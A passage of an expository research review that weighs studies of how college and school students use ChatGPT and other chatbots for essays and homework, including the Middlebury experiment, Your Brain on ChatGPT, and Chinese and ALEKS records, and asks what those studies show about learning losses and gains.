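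### Following the text into the essay

*Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) examined students' messages to see what they requested from AI and their essays to see what they used, in six classes at Boston University. The teachers gave every student ChatGPT Plus, taught several ways of using it, and allowed AI to write up to half of a paper if students put that text in blue.

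Students asked ChatGPT for new text in 18.6 percent of 290 messages. In another 24.5 percent, they asked it to revise existing text, which could include finishing a draft, so they may have had it do some of the writing in as many as 43 percent of the messages. In the papers, 8.2 percent of the words were marked as AI text, and about half the students used none.

That 8.2 percent may well understate the figure for students in general. These students had signed up knowing that the classes would experiment with AI, and the study relied on them to mark their own text honestly. Only 50 of the 89 enrolled let the researchers study their papers, and 34 shared their chats. Counting words can also understate what students hand over to AI. Half of the blue text was discussion, analysis or synthesis, which is much of what a research paper is meant to make students practise.

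Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, recorded every keystroke and paste as 77 US college students wrote about automation, with a version of ChatGPT in another tab. As in the invented class, the share that bypasses the thinking depends on whether one counts messages, students or submitted essays. In 43 percent of the 320 messages about writing, students handed over planning, wording and reviewing all at once, for example by asking for an entire essay or a conclusion. More than half the students sent at least one such message. Twenty-six percent of students simply asked for a complete essay, and 19.5 percent submitted an essay written entirely by ChatGPT.

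The students' messages alone would have been misleading about who bypassed the thinking. The paste records showed that seven students who asked ChatGPT for ideas or information pasted its replies straight into their essays, while others who asked for a whole essay used it as a reference and wrote their own.

Keystrokes also can't show whether a student thought of a sentence or rephrased something ChatGPT wrote, as Jelson and colleagues point out. Ines's reworded version of the assistant's argument would look like her own in a keystroke log too. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that watching an interaction may not reveal how learners meant to divide the work. Students' sense of ownership doesn't settle the question either, since those who used ChatGPT mainly for planning or reviewing felt as much ownership of their essays as those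 who never opened it.

### What goes with bypassing?

Grading might explain why Jelson's students handed over so much more to AI than the Boston students. Jelson and colleagues told participants to write as if for a grade, but their work wasn't graded, and the reward was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card. The Boston papers counted towards a course. However, the Boston students also had months of instruction and met their teachers to discuss drafts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grades. Grades could also push students towards bypassing if they expect AI text to score better. At Middlebury, groups of students who more often believed that AI improves grades also used it more, but this is a group-level correlation and covers any use of AI, not just bypassing.

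Students often blame time pressure. A third of the written comments at Middlebury mentioned saving time, and students described using AI for first drafts or routine assignments when deadlines were close. The study of foreign-language writers suggests that a time limit may have led its AI-dominant group to work in the quickest way. Yet in Poquet and colleagues' experiment, the full offloaders rated their time pressure at 3.44 and the students who used no AI at 3.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups were small and everyone had the same one-hour session, so the result provides little evidence about students with several essays due at once.

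In the survey that Medzerian describes, students whose professors encouraged thoughtful use of AI were significantly more likely to use it to learn. The encouragement may have caused this, but keen students may also be more likely to choose such professors or remember their advice. The Boston results fit either explanation, because there was no comparison class without the instruction.

The best evidence on trust and confidence comes from Jelson and colleagues, who surveyed students before they wrote. The study's closest measure of trust was how useful students rated ChatGPT. Each extra point on that scale was associated with about a third more requests that handed everything over to ChatGPT. Students who found ChatGPT easy to use made fewer of these requests, perhaps because they knew what else to ask for.

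Less confident writers sent more messages, as the research on reminders would suggest, but they used the extra messages to ask for help with wording and revising. Confidence had almost no relationship with handing over the whole job, which goes against the idea that students bypass the thinking mainly because they believe they can't write. All these results are somewhat less reliable than they look, because the statistical model assumes that message counts vary much less between students than they did here, where one student sent 27 messages and half sent two or fewer.

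### A kind of person, or a choice?

Jelson and colleagues sorted their 77 students into six "personas". The 25 students in the largest group handed over the whole job in nearly every message. But each student wrote only one essay, so a persona may describe how a student worked that afternoon rather than a lasting type like Paul or Ines. Poquet and colleagues' groups have the same limitation.

Two findings suggest that the situation matters a lot. In the Technion's mathematics courses, students mostly asked the AI to explain or solve something and seldom showed it their own work. They showed it more often in courses with open-ended writing, but those courses may attract different kinds of students, which might explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes avoided that problem by asking the same people about different rules. With no restrictions, 52.5 percent said they would be likely to use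 AI, compared with 13.4 percent under a ban. These figures are stated intentions, though, and cover every kind of use.

Many students also bypass the thinking more often than they think they should. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 53 percent of physics students said before a lesson on language models that they used them to get solutions more often than was best for learning, and 75 percent said so afterward. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that they were using AI more, since their idea of the right amount had gone down. These students evidently don't bypass the thinking out of conviction, but may be giving in to convenience one assignment at a time or following a settled habit that they dislike.

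Researchers would need records of the same students over many assignments to tell those apart, with loose and tight deadlines, in subjects the students care about and subjects they don't. In the mathematics study, 15 students shared their chats for all three tasks. That is the right kind of data, but there is far too little of it to estimate how many students have a fixed habit.

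## What happens to learning when students write with AI?

Chat logs can show that Paul had an assistant write his essay, but not what he would have learned by writing it himself. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign who may use an assistant, then test everyone without one. Only a few experiments have done this with essays, and their results are less negative than the predictions might suggest. In the most thorough one, students with access to ChatGPT knew slightly more about their topic afterward than students without it. Others found that students with an assistant wrote better essays but learned no more, or that some writers couldn't quote a sentence from an essay they had finished minutes earlier.

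### Thirty-five minutes, with or without ChatGPT

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes, who also ran the Middlebury survey, conducted an experiment at the same college (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic most of them hardly knew (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. One question asked whether technical, economic or political barriers to carbon capture were the most critical to overcome first.

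Every student got a short introductory text and could search the web. For each time slot, Contractor and Reyes randomly picked one of two computer rooms where students could also use AI, and the browsers in that room had a ChatGPT account open. Right after writing the essay, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without any aids. About a week later, 205 of the students came back for a second session. They hadn't been told to expect more tests, but they were given ten new questions and a second essay on the same topic, this time without AI or notes.

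Students without AI answered 56 percent of the questions correctly in the first session, up from about 30 percent before they started. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the students without AI were down to 50 percent, and the AI group's lead had shrunk to 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. These leads amount to about a third of a question on the first test, which had five questions, and four tenths of a question on the second, which had ten. The later lead is also less certain, because if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the first test.

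These are intention-to-treat effects, so they count the three in ten students in the AI room who never opened the ChatGPT account. For students who used ChatGPT because they had access to it, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 10 points at first and 5.5 points after a week.

Graders also scored the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but ChatGPT had written some of the text. The second essay is better evidence of what students learned because everyone wrote it unaided. The AI group still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this result is about as uncertain as the later test score. Its biggest advantage was in the use of evidence and examples. These students had apparently learned things they could use in an argument, at least about the same topic. Neither essay tested whether they would argue better about a new topic, such as Ines's question about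 zoos.

Some of the first test's result may come from cheating. More students in the AI room broke the rules by looking things up during the test, according to both the supervisors and the students' own admissions. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, though other corrections preserve most of the effect. In the second session, nobody admitted to breaking the rules and the supervisors caught no one, so that session doesn't have this problem.

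Going by the students' own time records, AI may have helped by freeing time for reading and searching. Both groups worked for about the same time, but those with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of it on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching. The screenshot experiments left it unclear whether people who hand over one part of a task put more into the rest. The students with AI did, though they had little else to do and a test to pass. They also enjoyed the work somewhat more, rating it about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those without AI.

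Students in both rooms nevertheless rated their own knowledge about equally. Those without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, while those with AI guessed 3.0 points, which is close to the estimated effect.

### Ines and Paul in the same room

An average gain could hide a large benefit for students like Ines and a loss for students like Paul. To check, a research assistant read the conversations of the 75 students who used the ChatGPT account. *Augmentation* users worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, while *automation* users had it do the work for them. These categories roughly match engaging and bypassing. Others did both, and two students had only off-topic conversations.

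The table shows how far each group was above or below the students without AI, in standard deviations:

| Group | Students | First test | First essay (AI allowed) | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The automation users handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage on a test a week later, while the augmentation users kept most of their lead. This looks like what the theory predicts, but there were only seven automation users. Based on the standard error, their true difference on the later test could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.0 standard deviation to a gain of 0.5.

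The number of automation users also depends on who labels the conversations. A language model labelling the same conversations put 18 students in that group instead of seven. Contractor and Reyes counted 32 percent of AI users as automation users in the July version of the paper, compared with 9 percent in the October revision used here. The July version also reported only a slight improvement in the first essays.

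The automation users' essay quality in the table fell from +1.50 to −0.14, which is statistically significant but very weak evidence about learning. An AI detector flagged 86 percent of the text in their first essays, so those marks mostly measured ChatGPT's writing, while the second set measured the students' own. Their marks would have fallen just as steeply even if they had learned as much as everyone else. If they had learned less, their second essays would be worse than those of the students without AI, and −0.14 is too close to zero to establish that.

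A deeper problem with comparing these groups is that students chose how to use ChatGPT, since Contractor and Reyes randomized only who had access to it. Five of the seven automation users were men, compared with about a quarter of the augmentation users. The automation users also knew more at the start, answering 43 percent of the initial questions correctly, compared with 27 percent for the augmentation users. Statistical controls can adjust for differences like these, but not for how much a student cared about the topic.

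If Paul had been in the group without AI, he might have skimmed the introductory text, strung some of its phrases together and remembered just as little a week later. That group presumably included people like him, but we can't identify them. The last row of the table therefore compares seven people who chose to delegate with about a hundred people of every kind, and some of the difference may come from the people rather than how they used ChatGPT. The augmentation users may likewise have been keener than average. Contractor and Reyes call these results descriptive.

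Better evidence would come from assigning students at random to use the same AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that come close, which used written advice, a required set of steps or a modified assistant to steer some learners towards augmentation. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and the other two found no benefit. One of the four is Bastani and colleagues' study of a maths tutor that withheld answers.

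The mixed users, who had ChatGPT write for them but also asked it for explanations, did at least as well on both tests as the students who only asked for explanations. With 20 students, this may be chance. If it isn't, getting a text from an assistant does little harm to what people learn about the topic as long as they also try to understand it, which would fit the research on worked examples.

### Why the fixed time matters

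Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain their results. In the model, a student divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and the quality of her essay depends on her writing and her knowledge. If she uses AI as a tutor, each minute of research teaches her more. If she has it write the essay, she loses the practice of writing and a reason to do research, because knowing more no longer improves the essay she hands in. The net effect on her learning depends on how much she gains from tutoring, how much she delegates and how much she cares about knowing the material.

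The experiment's conditions favoured tutoring, and homework seldom has any of them. Students sat in a supervised room with their phones put away, and most used the full 35 minutes. They knew a test was coming, and correct answers earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes, so they had a reason to learn the material apart from writing the essay.

At home, Paul could have his essay after two minutes and spend the other 33 on something else. Even in the laboratory, the automation users finished about 15 percent sooner than the augmentation users and spent about a third less time on research. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results don't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning, since they measured how much students learn in a given time, not how much time they would choose to spend. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users did as well in exams as other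 students if they spent as long on their homework, and the losses were mainly among those who finished fastest.

Students in the AI room had ChatGPT in addition to the introductory text and web search that the other room had. The result can be different when ChatGPT replaces other sources. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked adults to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on the final test, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned, such as judging two meal plans. In their diaries, people in the ChatGPT group described letting the AI choose much of the information. Participants wrote no essays, so the study shows what can happen when people use ChatGPT to research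 an essay, but not when they use it to write one.

### Better essays without more knowledge

In *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2024), Yizhou Fan and colleagues reported a less encouraging result than Contractor and Reyes did. In a laboratory in China, 117 students read several texts in English, which was not their first language, then wrote an essay about them and revised it. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, one group could use ChatGPT, one could consult a human writing coach, one had a toolkit of checklists, and one had no help.

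The ChatGPT group's essays improved more than those of any other group, including students with a human coach. But the ChatGPT group didn't learn more about the topic than the others, and they did no better on transfer (using that knowledge in a new situation).

That doesn't quite contradict Contractor and Reyes, because with about 29 students in each group, only a difference in knowledge of around half a standard deviation or more would stand out reliably from chance. A gain of 0.28 could easily have gone unnoticed, as could an equal loss.

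The records of how students worked, which are more informative than the test scores, show that students with ChatGPT spent less time evaluating their essays and checking that they had understood the assignment. They also tended to paste in ChatGPT's text, although the researchers had instructed it not to write for students. Fan and colleagues call this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that writers depend on the AI for planning and checking they would otherwise do themselves.

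However, students with a human coach also went back to the texts less often, and revised mainly by talking to the coach. Part of the laziness may therefore come from being able to ask for help, whether from a person or an AI. The students with checklists spent the most time looking over their essays and showed signs of staying the most interested. A checklist can remind writers to look for weak arguments, but they still have to find those arguments themselves.

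### Can students remember what they handed in?

Contractor and Reyes tested what students knew about a topic. Paul may not even know what is in his own essay. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied this problem with 54 people, mostly students at five universities around Boston. In each of three sessions over four months, participants had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, eighteen could use websites but no AI, and eighteen had no tools.

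After each essay, an interviewer asked the writers to quote a sentence from it without looking. The table shows how many of the 18 in each group couldn't do so correctly:

| Session | ChatGPT | Websites | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The dramatic result in the first row fits the prediction that people remember less of text they didn't produce. People who searched the web also used an outside tool, but they wrote their own sentences and could quote them nearly as well as people who had no help.

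In the second row, the writers already knew that the question was coming, and 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users answered it. The earlier experiments on offloading and on word lists had also found smaller losses when people expected a test. The ChatGPT users may have just memorised a sentence for the interviewer, but if so, the first result reflects a lack of any reason to remember the text rather than a lost ability to remember it.

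Quoting a sentence is also a narrow test. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that understanding matters more than exact wording. The interviewers did ask people to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results.

### What did the brain recordings measure?

The experiment became famous for its brain recordings. While writing, all participants wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity through 32 electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues then estimated how strongly the signal at one electrode influenced the signal at another, which they call connectivity. Overall, connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in those who used websites and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

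A difference between the groups is unsurprising, because people without tools were composing for 20 minutes while some of the ChatGPT users were mostly reading and pasting, especially by the third session. The recordings are evidence that the groups were doing different things, but they don't measure learning. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, not necessarily less thinking.

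They also question the statistics. By their calculation, a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses on the recordings, and the paper doesn't make clear how they chose the analyses or corrected for running so many. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group even comes out ahead of the group without tools in the count of significant connections.

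The paper's boldest claim is that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt", meaning that people later think less well on their own. This claim rests largely on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. The nine who had used ChatGPT switched to writing without tools, and the nine who had written without tools switched to ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had written about before.

The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its second and third sessions. But this was their first unaided essay in the study, and their connectivity was stronger than that group's in its first session. They also had the advantage of a familiar topic. Everyone who repeated a topic also switched tools, so, as Stanković and colleagues point out, the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of repeating a topic.

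The quotation test from the fourth session should help, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. Seven of nine people in one group couldn't quote anything from their essays, compared with one of nine in the other. According to the results section, the group that struggled was now using ChatGPT, but according to the discussion, it had used ChatGPT before and now had to write without it. If the results section is right, the former ChatGPT users could quote their essays again as soon as they wrote them themselves, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if ChatGPT had left them with a cognitive debt.

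One result does suggest a longer-lasting difference. All nine people who had originally written without tools recognised the three questions they had answered in earlier sessions, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. Nine people per group is very few, and recognising a question doesn't show that someone can argue about it.

Apparently no one has published a reply to these criticisms or replicated the experiment. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) respond to press coverage instead. They ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain damage", and say that peer review had only just begun. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people pay little attention to text they take from ChatGPT when they don't expect questions about it, but very weak evidence of lasting harm.

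### Can practising with AI make people better writers?

A student could learn a lot about carbon capture without becoming a better writer, or the reverse. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing writing itself, using cover letters for job applications. People who had practised with AI examples later wrote better letters without AI than people who had practised alone.

This supports the third prediction, that studying a good text from an assistant can still teach. It also suggests that less effort in practice doesn't always mean less learning. But cover letters are especially easy to learn from examples. They follow a fairly fixed pattern, so a good one shows most of what a beginner needs, including what to mention, in what order and in what tone. A finished essay doesn't show most of the reasoning behind it, so examples from an assistant may teach students more about form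 than about how to work out an argument.

### How typical are these results?

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which students used AI while learning and then took a test without it. They included only studies with a comparison group that had no AI, and excluded studies of working professionals and adults recruited online. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average student with AI would therefore score higher than about 58 percent of those without it. The Middlebury results, 0.28 immediately and 0.21 after a week, are fairly typical of these experiments.

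The average combines very different studies. Most concern mathematics, programming or medicine, and hardly any involve an essay. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used an assistant built for teaching or lessons planned around one. Only one of the 14 studies, of 69 children and teenagers learning to program, had a separate test of what students remembered a week later. Those with AI did no better straight after the course but somewhat better a week later, though the later gain was only marginally significant.

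Results with ordinary chatbots vary widely. In Bastani and colleagues' study of Turkish schools, plain GPT-4 lowered later maths scores by 0.19 standard deviations. ChatGPT made almost no difference for students doing a Java exercise in Munich or practising Esperanto in Nottingham. But medical students who reviewed orthopaedics with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 higher than those who used ordinary internet resources. Dental students who used it for an assignment on radiation biology scored 0.52 higher than those who searched the literature.

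In the first three studies, students were practising something the chatbot could do for them, while the medical and dental students were mainly trying to find and understand information. This difference might explain some of the variation in results, but it isn't a firm rule. Two small German experiments on Python practice found gains of 0.25 and 0.42, neither statistically significant, and a study of medical interns in paediatric cardiology found no gain.

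An essay can involve both kinds of learning. The Middlebury students mostly had to understand an unfamiliar subject, which an assistant that explains things is well suited to help with. Ines and Paul already know what advertising is, and their teacher set the essay as practice in arguing. The encouraging average is much weaker evidence for that purpose, because almost none of the tests behind it required students to construct their own argument.

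## What do large studies of ordinary schoolwork show?

The Middlebury students worked in a supervised laboratory, but most students write their essays at home. What they do there is hard to observe and harder to connect to what they learn, so good evidence is scarce. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, cites a Stanford review in which only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education produced credible causal evidence.

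Two large studies from June 2026 found that students finished their work faster once chatbots were available, then did worse in exams taken without them. One study covers the main subjects in Chinese secondary schools and the other covers only mathematics, so applying their findings to essays takes some care.

### Better homework, worse exams

The first is the Chinese study that Contractor and Reyes cite, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). It used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80 percent used it, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Students download and submit their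 homework on a platform that records both times, which gives a rough measure of how long the work took.

Strömberg and colleagues could use a method called difference-in-differences because students started using AI at different times. For students who first used AI in March 2024, for example, they measure how much marks changed between February and a later month, such as September, then subtract the change over the same months among students who never took up AI. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a harder exam. They repeat the calculation for every starting month and average the results.

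Six to ten months after starting, AI users' homework marks were up by 18 percent of the average mark, and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam marks were down by 20 percent. The exam loss was small in the first month and grew for about half a year before levelling off. It was also larger for heavier users, at 30 percent for those who reported using AI for five or more hours a week and 5 percent for those who reported an hour or less.

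Losses took longer to appear in the entrance exams for high school and university. These exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of what the June exams tested. On average, AI users lost about 7 percent. Only those who had started at least two years earlier showed the full loss, which was 24 percent on the high school exam and 18 percent on the university exam. These much-quoted figures come from an unusual group, because anyone with two years of use by June 2025 had started before Doubao came out, when few classmates used AI and ChatGPT users needed a VPN to get around a ban.

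Teachers were unlikely to notice any of this. Each usually sees a student's marks in only one subject, where falls of this size are fairly common even without AI, and the homework was getting better. The strongest third of students, whom teachers wouldn't normally worry about, also lost more (24 percent) than the weakest third (16 percent). Research on offloading had suggested that the weakest students would offload the most. Perhaps the strongest had been learning more from their homework and so had more to lose.

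### How the study identified outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues had no chat logs, so they inferred from homework records how students used AI. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, and those who took longer did better on both the homework and the exams. More than half of the AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes. This group got very high homework marks, about what chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam marks.

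The study therefore counts AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, which is close to what this report calls bypassing. By that definition, 81 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. Half of these longer-term users finished in under 45 minutes, which the study calls full outsourcing.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long. They got higher homework marks than those non-users, which suggests they did use AI for the work. Their exam marks were close to average before they started using AI, so they weren't simply the best students.

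Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that AI users do as well as others, or better, once you control for how long they study. Riley objects in an earlier essay, *the 50 percent problem*, that controlling for study time erases the study's main finding. Richards's comparison can help show whether an hour of homework with AI teaches less than an hour without it. It can't show how taking up AI affects students overall, because most of them then spend less time on homework. There is also little evidence that AI users do better than others who study for as long. Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on their homework, each in a single month.

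### Could the losses really be this large?

The 20 percent fall in exam marks equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

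Part of the explanation is that students' averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than their marks in any one subject, so the same fall amounts to more standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues also point out that plain GPT-4 lowered exam marks by a similar 17 percent in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish experiment, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this was only 0.19 standard deviations. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison because a percentage of the average mark depends on how hard the test was. By that measure, the Chinese loss in maths was more than four times as large as the Turkish one.

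The starting dates are another weak point, since students reported them from memory, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. If many students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have seemed to fall before they started using AI, but the data show no such early fall. Dates that were too early would only make the decline look slower. Still, it's a little surprising that marks changed so sharply at dates students had to remember. Some students may also have hidden their AI use entirely, in which case the true loss is probably larger than the estimate.

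The method also assumes that, without AI, both groups' marks would have changed in the same way. Before the future users started, their exam marks were within about 0.2 percent of the never-users' and moving in parallel, which supports this assumption. But this can't rule out another event that affects a student in the same month they start using AI. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere, after which a child might both turn to AI and fall behind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that hardly any student without AI ever had their marks fall by 20 percent in six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when most students with such problems would not yet have been using it. Family problems may therefore explain some of the estimated effect but can't explain most of it.

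Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, also objects that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. This problem is less serious because losses also appeared in county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions, and in the entrance exams, which outside experts write and grade.

There is good evidence that taking up AI lowered marks in this county, but the comparison between outsourcers and other AI users is less reliable. It depends on homework time after students took up AI, which AI itself had changed. Students who kept working for an hour may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues accept that the link between homework time and exam marks among AI users may not be causal. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence that making Paul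 spend 20 more minutes on his homework would protect his marks.

### Word problems and graphs

The second study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed ten years of student records instead of surveying students. The records came from ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The study compared word problems, which students can copy into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. Graph problems were much harder to hand over to a chatbot, so any change caused by AI should show up mainly in the word problems.

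After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to the time they spent on graph problems, by 26.9 percent over eleven quarters (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 34 percent). FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that students spent about four minutes per word problem before the release and less than three after. The relative time fell 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, but didn't detectably change in fifth grade, where children probably have less freedom to use a chatbot.

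To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 12 million answers from a test that places new college students in maths courses. Students' time on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't change when it was supervised.

Colleges often let students practise on the platform and retake the placement test, and the study used these retakes to measure what students had retained. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on its estimate of what a student knows, which would distort the comparison, so the analysis includes only the one question in 30 that it picks without using that estimate. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent on supervised tests but rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones. It's hard to think of an explanation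 other than AI that would move the two results in opposite directions.

A 25 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller fall in the share of answers that are correct. If 80 percent were correct before, the odds would drop from four to one to three to one, which is 75 percent correct. FutureEd equates the result with a drop from 80 to 60 percent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The confidence interval runs from a 2 percent fall in the odds to a 44 percent fall, so in this example the new figure could be between 69 percent and just under 80 percent.

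Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. They also took practice times and placement test results from different students, so the study can't show that students who rushed their practice forgot more. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, the pattern across problem types, ages and supervision makes AI by far the most likely cause of the change in study time. The evidence on retention is much weaker, but it points in the same direction as the Chinese exams.

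### More learning per minute, less learning in total

These losses seem to conflict with the laboratory results, especially the gains that Contractor and Reyes found when students had ChatGPT for up to 35 minutes. But the total a student learns is the time spent multiplied by the learning per minute, and the Middlebury experiment was designed to measure the second. Suppose a student working alone learns one unit per minute, and a good explanation from an assistant raises that by 10 percent. These numbers are invented, apart from the 64 and 45 minutes, which come from the Chinese study:

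| How the student works | Minutes | Units per minute | Total learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64 | 1.0 | 64 |
| With AI explanations, same time | 64 | 1.1 | 70 |
| With AI explanations, stops early | 45 | 1.1 | 50 |
| Copies the AI's answers | 45 | 0.2 | 9 |

The student in the third row uses AI well and learns more per minute, but stops at 45 minutes and so learns less overall than the student who works alone. AI would have to raise learning per minute by about 42 percent to make up for the lost time. An experiment that keeps time equal compares only the first two rows, but students doing homework could fall into any of the four.

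Shorter homework alone can't explain the size of the Chinese losses. Students studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, including 7 to 9 hours on their main homework, and AI users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours. That is 5 or 6 percent of their study time, while their exam marks fell by 20 percent. But students who copy answers also lose most of what they would have learned in the time they still spend on homework, as in the last row. The main homework made up about 17 to 20 percent of the study week. If an hour of it teaches as much as an hour in class, students who learned nothing from it would lose about that share of their learning.

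This calculation is rough, because marks may not fall in proportion to hours and many users didn't outsource everything. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students probably handed over other schoolwork too. They also cite evidence that practice questions teach more than most other uses of the same time and prepare students to learn more from later lessons.

Incentives can explain why so few students used the saved time to study. The Middlebury students had a reason to study because they would soon be tested and could win prizes. In China, students got their homework marks first, and AI raised those marks. The loss showed up in an exam that might be weeks away, and students had no particular reason to blame the chatbot for their results.

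Students at home also choose their own tools. According to Strömberg and colleagues, AI tutors were often available in China for little or no money, but most students used general chatbots that answered immediately. An experiment that assigns everyone an AI tutor can show that the tutor works, but not that students would choose it.

Finally, short experiments can miss effects that build up slowly. The Chinese students took months to become fast at outsourcing, and someone who skips this month's algebra may also struggle with next month's. But the loss may shrink as people adapt. The loss after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, and it also shrank for a fixed group of early users.

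### How much of this applies to writing?

Paul can paste an essay question into a chatbot, as he can an ALEKS word problem, and paste the reply into his document, so we should expect unsupervised writing time to have fallen too. In the column that FutureEd republished, Rismanchian told the journalist Jill Barshay that he worries about the same thing happening in writing. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, he and other colleagues found that 20 percent relied heavily on chatbots for all the written assignments in a philosophy course. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

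What students lose is harder to carry over. Someone who copies the solution to a word problem gets no practice at solving it, but someone who asks an assistant for an outline may still write every sentence. The Chinese results by subject are the closest thing to a large-scale test:

| Subject | Change in monthly exam marks | Students reporting AI use in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −9% | 30–40% |
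| English | −17% | 55% |
| Mathematics | −22% | 66% |
| Social sciences | −27% | 30–40% |

The loss was smallest in Chinese, the subject in which these students learn to write in their own language. Writing may suffer less, perhaps because people also practise their first language outside homework, or fewer students may have used AI for Chinese. A Chinese exam also tests reading and knowledge of the language, so essay writing could have suffered badly without lowering the total score much.

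The social science results are hard to explain. Students reported using AI no more in these subjects than in Chinese, yet the loss in marks was three times as large. Even if half of all AI users had used it in the social sciences, those students would have had to lose more than half their marks to account for the overall loss, assuming the others lost nothing. Students may have underreported their use, or studied less in general once maths homework became easy. Something other than outsourced homework may also have lowered these marks, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the losses in other subjects too.

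University grades cover more writing but are a weaker measure of learning. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared University of Michigan courses by how much of the grade came from work that students could do with AI unsupervised, such as take-home essays and problem sets. If students were getting better marks by having AI do that work, grades should have risen more in courses with more of it after ChatGPT's release. Using records for 138,386 students, the researchers found either no effect or a small rise, depending on how long they assumed the pandemic had affected grading. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Similar studies in Israel and Texas found higher grades, though the rise in Israel was only about one point out of 100.

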